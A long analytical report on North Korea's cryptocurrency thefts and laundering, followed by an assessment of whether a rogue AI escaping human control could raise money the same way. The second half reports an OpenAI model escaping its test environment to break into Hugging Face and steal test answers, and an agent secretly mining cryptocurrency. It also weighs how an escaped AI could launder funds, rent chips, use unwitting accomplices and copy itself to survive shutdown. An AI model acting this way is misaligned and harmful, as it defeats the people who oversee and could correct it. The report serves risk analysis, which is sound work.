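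North Korea stole $6.8 billion to $8.1 billion in cryptocurrency from January to 29 October 2026, based on Chainalysis's counts. 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) reports that, after the Binance theft, Chainalysis counted $13.24 billion stolen since the start of 2021. Thefts from 2022 to 2025 account for $5.12 billion of that. Thefts in 2021 account for at most about $1.3 billion, which is what remains of Chainalysis's running total of $6.75 billion at the end of 2025 after subtracting the 2022 to 2025 thefts and the $0.3 billion stolen in 2020.

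The Taiwanese outlet noted that reports of the $13.24 billion did not make clear whether it included Binance. It must, because the other large thefts of 2026 add up to only about $1 billion. Sources also disagree about the period the $6.75 billion covers. The Record described it as the total since 2022, but the yearly figures add up to less than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* describes it as covering the past decade, which fits.

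Chainalysis also revises its figures. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* it calls its totals for criminal money lower bounds, since they cover only the addresses it has identified so far. But it later cut its estimate of what North Korea stole in 2022 from $1.7 billion to $1.1 billion, probably because it changed its mind about who had committed some of the thefts.

### Why the counts differ

TRM Labs had counted about $5.4 billion in stolen cryptocurrency by the end of 2025, roughly $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis. It attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to North Korea, while Chainalysis attributes 67 in 2023 and 2024 alone. TRM therefore seems to leave out many thefts that Chainalysis includes, either because they are small or because the evidence against North Korea is weak.

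Small thefts probably explain little of the $1.35 billion gap between Chainalysis's and TRM's totals. For 2024, Chainalysis counted 47 thefts and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team counted 31, but Chainalysis's total was only about $150 million higher. If Chainalysis's list includes all of the Team's thefts, the 16 extra ones averaged about $9 million. It would take about 150 thefts of that size to make up the gap, so Chainalysis and TRM more likely disagree about several large thefts.

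The Monitoring Team includes thefts as small as $200,000 but leaves out any that its members cannot attribute with high certainty. Its total is lower than Chainalysis's for 2024, as its stricter standard would suggest, but higher for 2023. The Team says North Korea stole about 50% more in 2024 than in 2023, which implies about $0.8 billion for 2023, whereas Chainalysis reports $0.66 billion. A stricter standard cannot explain the Team's higher figure, so the two must also differ about who committed particular thefts or how much the thieves took.

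The UN Panel's $3 billion figure for 2017 to 2023 included suspected cases. Chainalysis's running total to the end of 2023 works out at about $3.4 billion, which is fairly close.

The date used to price stolen coins matters most when someone discovers the theft late, as with Ronin, or when the thief keeps the coins. If a hacker steals 100 bitcoin at $50,000 each and sells them a year later at $80,000, the theft is worth $5 million when it happens but brings in $8 million. For 2026 the date hardly matters, since Binance's and Elliptic's values for the largest theft differ by less than $0.1 billion.

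The totals agree, but they may not independently confirm each other. In January 2026 the US State Department said North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the Monitoring Team's report, for a 2025 total of more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That $400 million is about the difference between the Team's $1.65 billion and the $2.02 billion that Chainalysis had published a month earlier, so the State Department may have subtracted one from the other.

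### How one theft changes a year

The Monitoring Team's list for January to September 2025 contains nine thefts worth $1.65 billion, an average of $183 million each. The Bybit theft accounts for 89% of the total. The other eight average $23 million, and the median theft, from a company called BitPro, was worth $12.3 million. The average for all nine is about 15 times the median, so it is a poor guide to what a typical theft brings in.

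A few large thefts also account for most of the 2024 list's total, though less so. The average theft was worth $38 million and the median $5 million, and three thefts (from DMM Bitcoin, PlayDapp and WazirX) made up 70% of the total.

In 2026 the money was even more concentrated in a few thefts. Binance, Bitget, KelpDAO and Drift together lost about $7.3 billion, which leaves roughly $0.1 billion for all of North Korea's other thefts that year in TRM's count. At the end of April, when TRM had counted only two North Korean thefts that year, Drift and KelpDAO, The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) gave a total of $577 million. Projecting the full year from those four months would have given about $1.7 billion.

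Yearly totals are a poor measure of whether the hackers are improving because they depend heavily on the largest theft. Excluding each year's largest theft, the totals for 2022 to 2026 fall between roughly $0.5 billion and $1.0 billion. If the Bybit theft had failed, the 2025 total would have been less than half the 2024 total. A government that depends on this income can't plan a budget around it, though it can save the money from a good year.

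### From gross to net

Four numbers determine how much of a theft North Korea can spend:

net = gross × (1 − share frozen) × (1 − brokers' cut) × (1 − loss from price moves and slippage)

Suppose North Korea steals $100 million. Issuers freeze 40%, which leaves $60 million. Brokers keep 10% of that, which leaves $54 million. North Korea then loses 10% of the remainder to falling prices and slippage (the worse price a seller gets by selling a lot at once). It ends up with $48.6 million, slightly less than half of what it stole.

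The table applies the formula to Binance. The low case assumes the laundering goes badly for North Korea, and the high case assumes it goes well.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross proceeds | $6.34 billion | $6.34 billion | **Sourced:** Binance |
| Share frozen | 45% | 43% | **Sourced:** Elliptic and the US government |
| Brokers' cut | 30% | 5% | **Assumed** |
| Loss from price moves and slippage | 30% | 3% | **Assumed**, with some evidence for the low case |
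| Net proceeds | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | Calculated |

The brokers' cut is the least certain input. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026) reports that outsiders sometimes buy the stolen coins at a discount, but does not give the size of the discount. The cut also matters far more than the choice between the two frozen shares, which changes the result by only about 4%.

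The evidence on slippage is better. Chainalysis found that the hackers moved $500 million in stablecoins into one wallet, then swapped $325 million of it for ether worth $285 million in nearly 20 minutes. They lost about 12% on these swaps, and probably less on later ones, when they had more time.

Prices also fell after the theft. The ether that Arbitrum's Security Council froze lost about a third of its value between early November and early December. The low case deducts 30% for price moves and slippage combined. That deduction is pessimistic, because the hackers also hold a lot of bitcoin and could wait for prices to recover. If prices rise, North Korea could end up with more than the high case.

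The formula treats the inputs as independent, though in practice they affect each other. For example, a broker who buys the coins early will want a bigger discount to cover later price falls. The low case includes both the large discount and the price fall, so it probably counts some of the loss twice.

Who bears the loss from a freeze also depends on when the coins change hands. Barnhart thinks the buyers bear it, but Owen and També report that, according to Elliptic, the handover often seems to happen after the money is in bitcoin. The issuers froze the Binance stablecoins before the hackers could convert them, so if that pattern held, North Korea bore the loss itself.

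Under the same assumptions about brokers and prices, and with only 4% of the stolen funds frozen, the Bybit theft would have brought in $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion. Binance lost more than four times as much as Bybit, but North Korea would gain only about two and a half times as much from the Binance theft. Not all of that money will arrive in 2026.

### Compared with the rest of North Korea's income

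North Korea publishes no usable national accounts. South Korea's central bank has put the North's annual output at around $30 billion in recent years, and by that estimate the net proceeds from Binance would equal 6 to 11% of a year's output. Foreign currency is a better comparison because the state needs it for imports.

The Monitoring Team estimated that cryptocurrency theft supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. Since it counted $1.19 billion in thefts that year, total foreign income must have been about $3.6 billion. The Team thinks that total was probably more than the country earned before the UN tightened its sanctions in 2016 and 2017. If so, theft and trade with Russia have made up for all the foreign income it lost to the sanctions.

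| Source of income | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency theft | $1.19 billion gross | 2024 |
| Arms sales to Russia | "Billions" of dollars | 2024 |
| Overseas labourers | $450–800 million | 2025 |
| IT workers | $350–800 million | 2024 |
| Recorded exports | A few hundred million dollars | Recent years |
| Banned coal exports | No reliable recent figure | – |
| All foreign currency | About $3.6 billion (implied) | 2024 |

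These estimates are not very consistent, and some overlap. The figure for labourers comes from the MSMT's 2026 report, which estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad. Those in Russia, where wages are generally higher than in China, earn about $7,500 a year on average. At that rate, 35,600 people would earn $267 million, but the report's lower estimate is $450 million. The report's estimate probably includes better-paid people such as IT workers, so adding the rows for labourers and IT workers would count some wages twice.

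Theft and overseas labour also leave only $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion of the $3.6 billion total for arms, coal, recorded exports and everything else. If Russia paid several billion dollars for weapons, either the Team's one-third figure is too high or Russia paid partly in goods such as fuel, which would not count as foreign currency. The $3.6 billion is therefore only a rough estimate.

The one-third figure also overstates theft's contribution, because the Team used gross values and ignored laundering losses. If brokers' cuts and price losses matched those in the Binance example and nothing was frozen, theft would have supplied between about a fifth and just under a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024.

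### Does cyber income supply half of the foreign currency?

The UN Panel of Experts gave a higher figure in March 2024, writing that North Korea's "malicious cyberactivities" generated about 50% of its foreign currency income, according to DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program*. The Panel attributed the figure to an unnamed member state.

The Panel's 50% and the Monitoring Team's one-third may both be right. They cover different years, and the Team says theft made up a larger share of income in 2023 than in 2024, when North Korea earned more from Russia. The Panel's wording is also broader and might include IT workers' wages. Adding estimates of those wages to the 2024 thefts raises the cyber share from a third to between 43% and 56%, so whether "half" is a fair description depends largely on whether the wages count as cyber income.

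If the Panel meant theft alone, its claim is harder to accept. The hackers stole $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion in 2023, so total foreign income would have been about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion. That income would have had to more than double in a year to reach $3.6 billion. Arms sales to Russia make a large rise plausible, but perhaps not one that large.

The share of North Korea's foreign currency that came from cryptocurrency theft in 2026 depends on whether the proceeds are counted gross or net. If the country's other foreign income stayed at its 2024 level of about $2.4 billion, the Binance theft alone would supply 73% of the year's total at its gross value. At its net value, it would supply 42 to 58%, assuming all the money arrived within the year. "About half" may therefore be a reasonable description of 2026, mainly because of that single theft in October.

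### The 40% claim about weapons

According to crypto.news, the same UN report also states that around 40% of the money for North Korea's weapons of mass destruction came from cyberattacks. Daily NK later made a different claim, that an estimated 40% of the stolen money goes to strategic military programmes.

Daily NK probably reversed the UN's claim by accident, and anyone who quotes its version could easily overstate or understate the military value of the thefts. For example, if North Korea stole $1 billion in a year and spent $500 million on weapons, the thefts would contribute $200 million if they funded 40% of the weapons spending, but $400 million if 40% of the stolen money went to weapons.

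The UN's version is also hard to test. North Korea doesn't publish what it spends on these weapons, and much of the cost must be for soldiers, engineers and materials that it can pay for in won. A government's estimate of the share would differ greatly depending on whether it counted the whole cost or only the part that needs foreign currency.

Still, the claim implies a rough upper limit on the weapons budget at the time. If "cyberattacks" means cryptocurrency theft, and all $0.8 billion stolen in 2023 went to weapons, then that sum was 40% of the budget and the programme cost about $2 billion a year. If some of the money went elsewhere, the programme cost less. The net proceeds from the Binance theft alone would therefore pay for at least ten months of such a programme if North Korea chose to spend them that way, which suggests that the 40% figure is out of date.

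## Where a rogue AI would resemble North Korea and where it would not

Writers on AI risk have cited North Korea's thefts since at least 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists ways an AI could gain power after escaping human control. The AI could copy itself to poorly monitored data centres, hire people for physical work, and steal money "similar to how North Korea already steals billions". The paper does not develop the comparison further.

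In one paragraph, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines someone releasing a capable AI without safeguards, perhaps with instructions to survive and spread. The AI could adopt the methods of rogue states such as North Korea and improve on them. It might spend stolen money on bigger projects and intercept private messages to blackmail its opponents. The paper doesn't discuss laundering, or whether North Korea's success depended on being a country.

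Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, doubts that an AI could spread by itself any time soon, but cites North Korea's thefts in 2022 as a reason to take seriously the idea that an AI could raise money through crime.

### The argument and its premises

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An actor shut out of lawful finance can steal large sums online.
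2. It can launder the money even after investigators have identified it.
3. It can buy what it needs with the proceeds.
4. A rogue AI would have the skills to do the same.
5. Therefore, exclusion from finance would not keep a rogue AI poor.

The argument also assumes that an AI would want money, which is plausible because money helps with almost any goal. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing calculations for a network), although nobody had told it to. A more doubtful assumption is that North Korea's success did not depend on anything an AI would lack.

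The cases support the first premise very well, and the break-ins required little that only a country has. The hackers got in through fake job interviews, tampered downloads and an altered web page. The state mainly contributed trained staff who could spend months on one target.

The second premise holds mainly for coins that nobody can freeze. The FBI named TraderTraitor within days of both the Bybit and Binance thefts, but this did not stop the laundering. After the Binance theft, stablecoin issuers did far more to stop it by quickly freezing tokens.

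Much less evidence supports the third premise. The charges against the banker Sim Hyon Sop link only a small sum in stolen coins to particular goods, and outsiders don't know how much North Korea's brokers keep or how often a purchase fails. An AI would also want different things, so even a complete list of North Korea's purchases would be weak evidence that an AI could buy what it wanted.

### Does AI have the skills?

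In 2024 Rohlf thought autonomous replication very unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems in real time. That reason no longer holds, because in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to its test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, AI models have recently matched or passed the best human hackers.

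Breaking in is only part of a large theft. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. North Korea's hackers needed these abilities when they matched a Safe developer's working hours or waited months for a victim's wallet to fill. Models have improved quickly since June, so the weakness may already be smaller.

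An AI would also have to avoid being robbed. Marino and Juels describe how an attacker tricked AIxbt, an agent with its own cryptocurrency, into sending him about $100,000 in ether. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. A capable rogue AI would presumably be more careful, but it could not get a mistaken payment reversed.

North Korea's use of AI partly supports the fourth premise. According to the OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI Tools to Steal $12 Million in Cryptocurrency* (2026), relatively unskilled hackers used ChatGPT and other tools to write malware and build fake websites, and took about $12 million from more than 2,000 victims. AI evidently made up for some of the technical skill they lacked. But the average victim lost only about $6,000, and the hackers worked for a state that already knew how to launder coins.

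### Why cryptocurrency matters more to an AI

Banks open accounts only for people or companies whose identity they can check. Holding cryptocurrency takes only a private key, which any computer can generate without permission. Marino and Juels therefore argue that developers should treat the mere ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, because it lets an AI acquire resources.

They expect three main effects. Nobody could easily stop or reverse an AI's payments. Investigators might be unable to trace the payments to an AI, or even tell that the payer was not human. And an AI could use smart contracts to pay strangers automatically on delivery, so neither side would have to trust the other.

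Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges check their customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens and anyone can read the ledger. How easily an AI could be cut off from its money therefore depends on which coin it holds. If it held stablecoins, the issuer could easily freeze them once someone had identified the AI's addresses.

The second effect could help an AI more than it helps North Korea. After a large theft, investigators already suspect North Korea and look for links to its earlier thefts, but a new AI would have no earlier thefts to link. It might not need to steal at first, since Rohlf thinks it could cover its running costs with programming, writing and other small jobs, which are much less likely than crime to attract the police. A rogue AI might then resemble North Korea's IT workers more than its hackers. It would face the same identity checks, which the workers get past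 with borrowed names and bank accounts, so cryptocurrency is useful but not essential.

North Korea and a rogue AI also differ in legal status. Sanctions forbid banks to deal with North Korea, whereas banks would refuse an AI because it is not a legal person. A rogue AI would not technically be a sanctioned actor, so a company that unknowingly sold it something would not be breaking sanctions. Governments might find it hard to sanction one, because the American law at issue in the Tornado Cash case covers property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. A court could still order the seizure of coins that an AI had stolen, since they would belong to the victim.

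Marino and Juels suggest spending limits and wallets that need a human signature. These would be useful for agents that developers supply with money, but an escaped AI could create a wallet with neither. Checks at exchanges and by stablecoin issuers would matter more against that kind of AI.

### What North Korea has and an AI would lack

| Difference | North Korea | A rogue AI | Whom it favours |
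|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Most hackers live beyond the reach of foreign police | Runs on computers in somebody's jurisdiction | North Korea |
| Larger powers | China and Russia tolerate its people | Has no protector at first | North Korea |
| Brokers | Expect repeat business | Have never dealt with it | North Korea |
| Experience | More than ten years | Only what it has read | North Korea |
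| After exposure | Survives, with a few more sanctions | Owners may switch off its computers | North Korea |
| Speed | Depends on human staff | Works faster and around the clock | The AI |
| Staff | Trains hackers for years | Copies itself if it has enough computers | The AI |
| Wages | Very low | None, but computing costs money | The AI, slightly |
| Purchases | Must often cross a border | Mostly available online | The AI |
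| Human accomplices | Has many, and police catch some | Needs some, who may not know it is an AI | Mixed |
| Defenders' use of AI | Makes its hackers easier to spot | Does the same, but it can adapt quickly | Mixed |

Unlike North Korea, an AI would have no territory, and this is probably its greatest handicap. The hacker who robbed the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 had no government to protect him. He kept most of the stolen bitcoin for more than five years, but he lived in New York, where American agents arrested him in 2022. They had found the keys in his online storage and recovered most of the coins. Nobody can arrest an AI, but its keys would also have to be on some computer, which agents could search.

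Several writers doubt that threats would work on an AI. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," Rohlf writes. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect on an AI that could copy itself and obtain its own computing power. But sanctions and indictments haven't deterred North Korea's hackers either, so a rogue AI would mostly resemble North Korea in this respect. The paper is less convincing about force, because an AI that tried to preserve itself would have something to lose, and people who found its computers could switch them off whether or not it responded to threats.

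Exposure would be much more dangerous for a rogue AI than for North Korea. No country will bomb the Reconnaissance General Bureau over a cryptocurrency theft, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If investigators traced a theft to a rogue AI, data centre operators around the world would have reason to search for it, and most governments would probably help. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing teams and resources for such a search.

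An AI could make itself harder to remove by copying itself. If it had 20 copies and searchers had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, there would be a 64% chance that at least one survived. The true chance would probably be lower, because copies of the same program are likely to hide in similar ways, and finding one would help searchers find the rest.

North Korea's brokers expect it to bring them more coins, so a broker who cheats it gives up future business. A broker would have no such reason to deal honestly with an AI selling the proceeds of its first theft, and could keep the coins and disappear. The AI could earn a reputation over several years if it survived that long.

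Some of these disadvantages might not be permanent. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest that a rogue AI could offer a country advanced weapons technology in return for protection. A willing government could give it a safe place to run and perhaps introduce it to brokers. But that government would also have strong reasons to copy the AI or seize control of it, and an AI under government control would no longer be rogue.

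An AI would also start with more knowledge than North Korea did in 2014. Generous and colleagues point out that developers train models on published methods for detecting malicious behaviour, and compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. A model may well have read about every theft in the public record. But it could not learn from its training which brokers are reliable, because nobody publishes that.

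### What an AI would have and North Korea lacks

An AI could buy what it needs much more easily than North Korea can, because it would mainly want computing power, which it could rent online. Marino and Juels describe a payment standard, x402, that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins. An AI that could pay its suppliers directly in coins would not need to turn them into cash, the step where North Korea depends most on its brokers.

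A company that rents out computers could cut off a rogue AI at any moment, whereas North Korea can keep using equipment such as a radio once it has arrived. The AI would also have to keep paying for its computers. Rohlf observes that it would know exactly when its resources would run out, and could make them last longer by accepting less accurate results. It could therefore get by with less laundering than North Korea, but it would need a steadier income. North Korea can survive a year without a large theft, but an AI that depends on rented computers might not.

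A human team has to divide its people among targets, while an AI with enough computers could run many copies of itself and make a similar effort against hundreds of exchanges at once. Those computers would cost money, though, and the AI would be competing for them with companies and governments.

Saving on wages is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because North Korea already lets its IT workers keep very little.

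An AI's speed would help it most after a theft. A faster thief might have swapped more of the Binance stablecoins before the issuers froze them, but speed would not increase the number of buyers. Before a theft, the hackers spend much of their time waiting for someone to answer a message or open a file, and an AI would have to wait for them too.

### Accomplices and defenders

An AI would need people to show identity documents, collect cash or plug in equipment. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people hired for such tasks may not know they are helping to commit a crime, and so may not be liable for it. In its example, an AI asks someone to hire a van that terrorists later use. AI agents can already pay people to do physical tasks through some websites.

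The essay goes too far when it predicts that the legal system would fail completely, because the police can question innocent helpers as well as guilty ones, and the innocent ones may be more willing to talk. An AI's helpers would probably leave evidence, as Christina Chapman did at her laptop farm, although that evidence might lead only to another rented computer.

Smart contracts would solve only part of the trust problem. Marino and Juels note that automatic payment works if the contract can confirm that the supplier has met the conditions. Delivery of a digital file is easier to confirm than a visit to a bank, so an AI might safely buy stolen passwords but still have to trust the person who collects its cash.

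Defenders also have AI. Hugging Face used a different model, whose weights anyone can download, to work out what the intruder had done. Rohlf expects AI to help defenders a great deal and attackers only slightly, because companies can use it to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think attackers have the advantage where software goes unrepaired for years, as in power grids, but are more optimistic about software that companies update often.

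Cryptocurrency exchanges can update their software quickly, which favours Rohlf's view. But many of the large thefts began with a deceived employee rather than unpatched software. Companies also have to act on what they know, and CSIS reports that before Bybit was robbed, it kept using Safe's software despite knowing that it was incompatible with another of its security services. AI would probably help defenders most by checking requests before a wallet signs them, because even a quick alarm after the transfer can come too late, as it did at Binance.

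### Is North Korea a rare exception?

The public hears mostly about large cryptocurrency thefts that succeed. Nobody keeps a list of the groups that never got into an exchange, had their coins frozen or went to prison after their first theft. If only one would-be thief in a thousand does as well as North Korea, its success is poor evidence that another will. Iran is also under heavy sanctions and has skilled hackers, yet nobody attributes cryptocurrency thefts on this scale to it. Iran may have tried less hard because it can sell oil, but North Korea may also owe its success to an unusual combination of need, training, protection and luck.

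This is a strong objection to a forecast that any particular rogue AI would become rich, but it does not refute the more modest claim that an actor without a bank account can, because a single example establishes that. Hendrycks and his co-authors mostly make the modest claim, since they write about what an AI could do.

Stealing large sums is also less rare than the objection implies. According to *AI vs. DPRK Crypto Theft*, thieves took more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which $2.02 billion was linked to North Korea and about $1.4 billion was taken by others. North Korea is more unusual because it has kept stealing for a decade while its opponents knew it was responsible, and this is the part of its record that depends most on having a territory.

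AI may also make the necessary skill more common. Niv Yehezkel of Chainalysis said in the Miami Herald that elite hackers used to be few, but that "almost anyone is just a subscription away" from working like one. If he is right, the low success rate of past thieves is weaker evidence of how future thieves will do. But a rogue AI would also have many more rivals for the same badly protected wallets, and exchanges would have more reason to protect them.

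An AI with many copies might also succeed even if each attempt were unlikely to work. With a one in a thousand chance per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would give it a 63% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model would share its weaknesses. If there were a 50% chance that a common flaw would make every attempt fail, the overall chance of success would fall to about 32%, and more attempts could not raise it above 50%.

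## How much a rogue AI could raise by the same means

A rogue AI could raise less or more than North Korea does from theft. It might fail at every theft it tried, or sell its first coins to a broker who never paid. It might also steal more than North Korea, which can attack only as many targets as its trained hackers have time for. The Binance theft shows that one sanctioned actor can take $6.34 billion in an evening, but it indicates what an AI could take only if both face the same limits.

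### What limits a thief's income

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who studied attacks on smart contracts in a 2025 project with the AI company Anthropic, found that the proceeds of an attack depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no clear connection with how complicated the attack was. Better hacking skills could therefore let an AI rob more targets, but would not increase the amount each one held.

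The contracts behind DeFi services hold tens of billions of dollars, according to *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), but thieves have taken surprisingly little of this by exploiting flaws in the code. *CyberChainBench* covers 539 such attacks from 2020 to 2026 in which the attacker made a verified profit. They brought in $1.1 billion in total, including $513 million from a single attack. The collection is incomplete, but an AI that had carried out every attack in it would have stolen less than the Bybit hackers took in a day. To match North Korea, an AI would have to rob exchanges too, and probably no other exchange keeps as much in hot wallets as Binance did.

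The share frozen would again depend mostly on which coins the thief took, so an AI that stole the same mix as North Korea could expect to lose a similar share.

Brokers can handle only a limited amount at a time. Elliptic estimates that launderers moved $1 billion of the Bybit money in six months, or about $2 billion a year. At that rate, the unfrozen $3.5 billion from Binance would take 21 months to launder. The true capacity may be much higher, because the same Chinese networks also handle the proceeds of online scams. But an AI that tried to sell coins in 2027 would compete for brokers with North Korea, which already has billions of dollars' worth to sell.

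Selling quickly also lowers the price, which cost the Binance hackers about 12% on some of their swaps. A thief can reduce this loss by waiting, but an AI that had to pay for its computers every month might not be able to wait.

Finally, victims improve their defences. If this made each theft bring in 30% less than the one before, a series that began with $1 billion would continue with $700 million and $490 million, and would never total more than about $3.3 billion. North Korea's record shows no such decline, even excluding each year's largest theft. The hackers seem to have changed their methods as fast as their victims improved their defences.

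A wave of thefts by AI might provoke a faster response. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued security fixes at record rates in the months after a June 2026 warning about AI. Smart contracts are harder to protect this way because many cannot be changed after release. Their developers hold contests and hire security firms to find flaws before release, but costly thefts remain common (*Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, 2026).

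### Three scenarios

The earlier formula for estimating North Korea's net proceeds can also give rough figures for an AI. The table assumes that brokers would keep 10 to 50% of an AI's coins, compared with 5 to 30% for North Korea, because they wouldn't know the seller. For the two large thefts, the table uses the share that issuers and others actually froze.

The third scenario is 50 small thefts in a year, slightly more than the 47 that Chainalysis counted for North Korea in 2024. Each brings in $5 million, the median in the Monitoring Team's list for that year. Small sales hardly move the market, so the assumed price loss is lower.

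| Scenario | Gross proceeds | Share frozen | Brokers' cut | Price loss | Net proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bybit-sized theft | $1.46 billion | 4% | 10–50% | 3–30% | $0.5–1.2 billion |
| One Binance-sized theft | $6.34 billion | 43–45% | 10–50% | 3–30% | $1.2–3.2 billion |
| 50 small thefts in a year | $250 million | 5–20% | 10–50% | 1–10% | $90–210 million |

A Binance-sized theft that is laundered badly would bring in about as much as a Bybit-sized theft that is laundered well, despite being more than four times as large. How well an AI launders the money could therefore matter as much as how much it steals.

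All three scenarios assume that the thefts succeed. If an AI had only a 5% chance of completing a Binance-sized theft, its expected net proceeds would be $60 million to $160 million, roughly the same as from the small thefts. The small thefts would also better suit its need for a steady income.

Exploiting flaws in smart contracts would be a slow way to raise even that much. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection brought in $49,000, so an AI would need about 100 thefts of that size to equal one $5 million theft.

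### What the money would rent

The price of renting an AI chip varies with the model and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 an hour, an advanced chip costs about $26,000 a year. The net proceeds of a Bybit-sized theft would pay for 19,000 to 47,000 chips for a year, and those of a Binance-sized theft for 46,000 to 120,000. The small thefts would pay for 3,400 to 8,100. At $6 an hour, the number of chips in each case would halve.

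These sums are tiny compared with what the largest companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. Even the high estimate for a Binance-sized theft is 0.4% of that, so a rogue AI could not steal enough to match the resources of the companies that build AI.

Staying in operation would cost far less. Suppose a large model needs 100 chips to run, which can run many copies of it at once. Renting them would cost $2.6 million a year. Even the low estimate for the small thefts would pay for 34 such groups of chips.

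### Could an AI spend what it stole?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found no decisive barrier to a rogue AI earning money to support itself. One of its examples was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company to pay money into the wrong account. METR estimated that AIs capturing 5% of the proceeds of this fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

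That estimate implies that the fraud brings in at least $4 billion a year. The 5% share is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the resulting $200 million is before any deductions. An AI would need people to open bank accounts to receive the money, and banks can sometimes reverse the transfers. If banks recovered 20% of the $200 million and the people who opened the accounts kept 30% of the rest, the AI would have $112 million, near the bottom of the range for the small cryptocurrency thefts. METR's example therefore suggests that an AI could raise about as much without using cryptocurrency.

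Some people who accept that crime is hard to stop still think it would be relatively easy to stop a rogue AI from buying computing power. A thief can choose among thousands of victims, but far fewer companies supply advanced chips in large numbers, and governments could make those companies check their customers. The AI would also become easier to find as it grew, because more copies would need more chips.

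Others answer that the checks would have to be extremely strict. Many chips are already in private hands around the world, and some companies rent them out while asking for little or no identification. An AI could also buy chips through hired people or front companies. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep looser ones to attract business.

This answer is convincing for small purchases but much less so for large ones, because a customer renting 40,000 chips would attract attention almost anywhere, unlike one renting 100. Even people who doubt that governments could shut a rogue AI down completely tend to accept that governments could deny it most of the world's chip supply.

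The AI might then be limited more by what it could spend than by what it could steal. If it could rent no more than 2,000 chips without being discovered, it would spend about $53 million a year on them, less than the low estimate for the small thefts. A Binance-sized theft would be of little extra use, except to pay people or keep in reserve, and would prompt exchanges and police forces around the world to look for the thief.

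### What AI models have done in tests

Xiao and colleagues built a test called SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models attacked copies of the contracts on simulated ledgers. Together, the models successfully attacked 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

The models might have been repeating attacks from their training data, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that thieves had robbed after that data ended. Three models together succeeded against 19 of these, or 56%, compared with 51% for the full set. Memory therefore does not seem to explain the success rate. But the 19 attacks brought in at most $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

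The researchers also tested two of the models on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. Four days later, a real thief independently found one of the flaws and took about $1,000.

The models' simulated proceeds had been doubling about every 1.3 months. Another year at that rate would multiply $4.6 million by about 600, to $2.8 billion, more than twice the value of all the attacks Huang and colleagues collected. Xiao and colleagues expect the growth to level off. It would have to, because the contracts hold a limited amount of money.

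In June 2026 Huang and colleagues found that the best AI agent, which used GPT-5.5, could take $57.4 million from 200 contracts in simulation, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. On average it captured 43.7% of what the real thief had taken. But the researchers had told it where the flaw was. When it had to find and classify flaws itself, it succeeded in 37.5% of cases. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, an agent doing both would capture about 16% of the money. Newer models would probably do better.

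Breaking into a company's network is closer to what North Korea's hackers did at Binance, and AI models have quickly become better at it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

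The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, though a rogue AI might not have any safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Models have also done less well in tests on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

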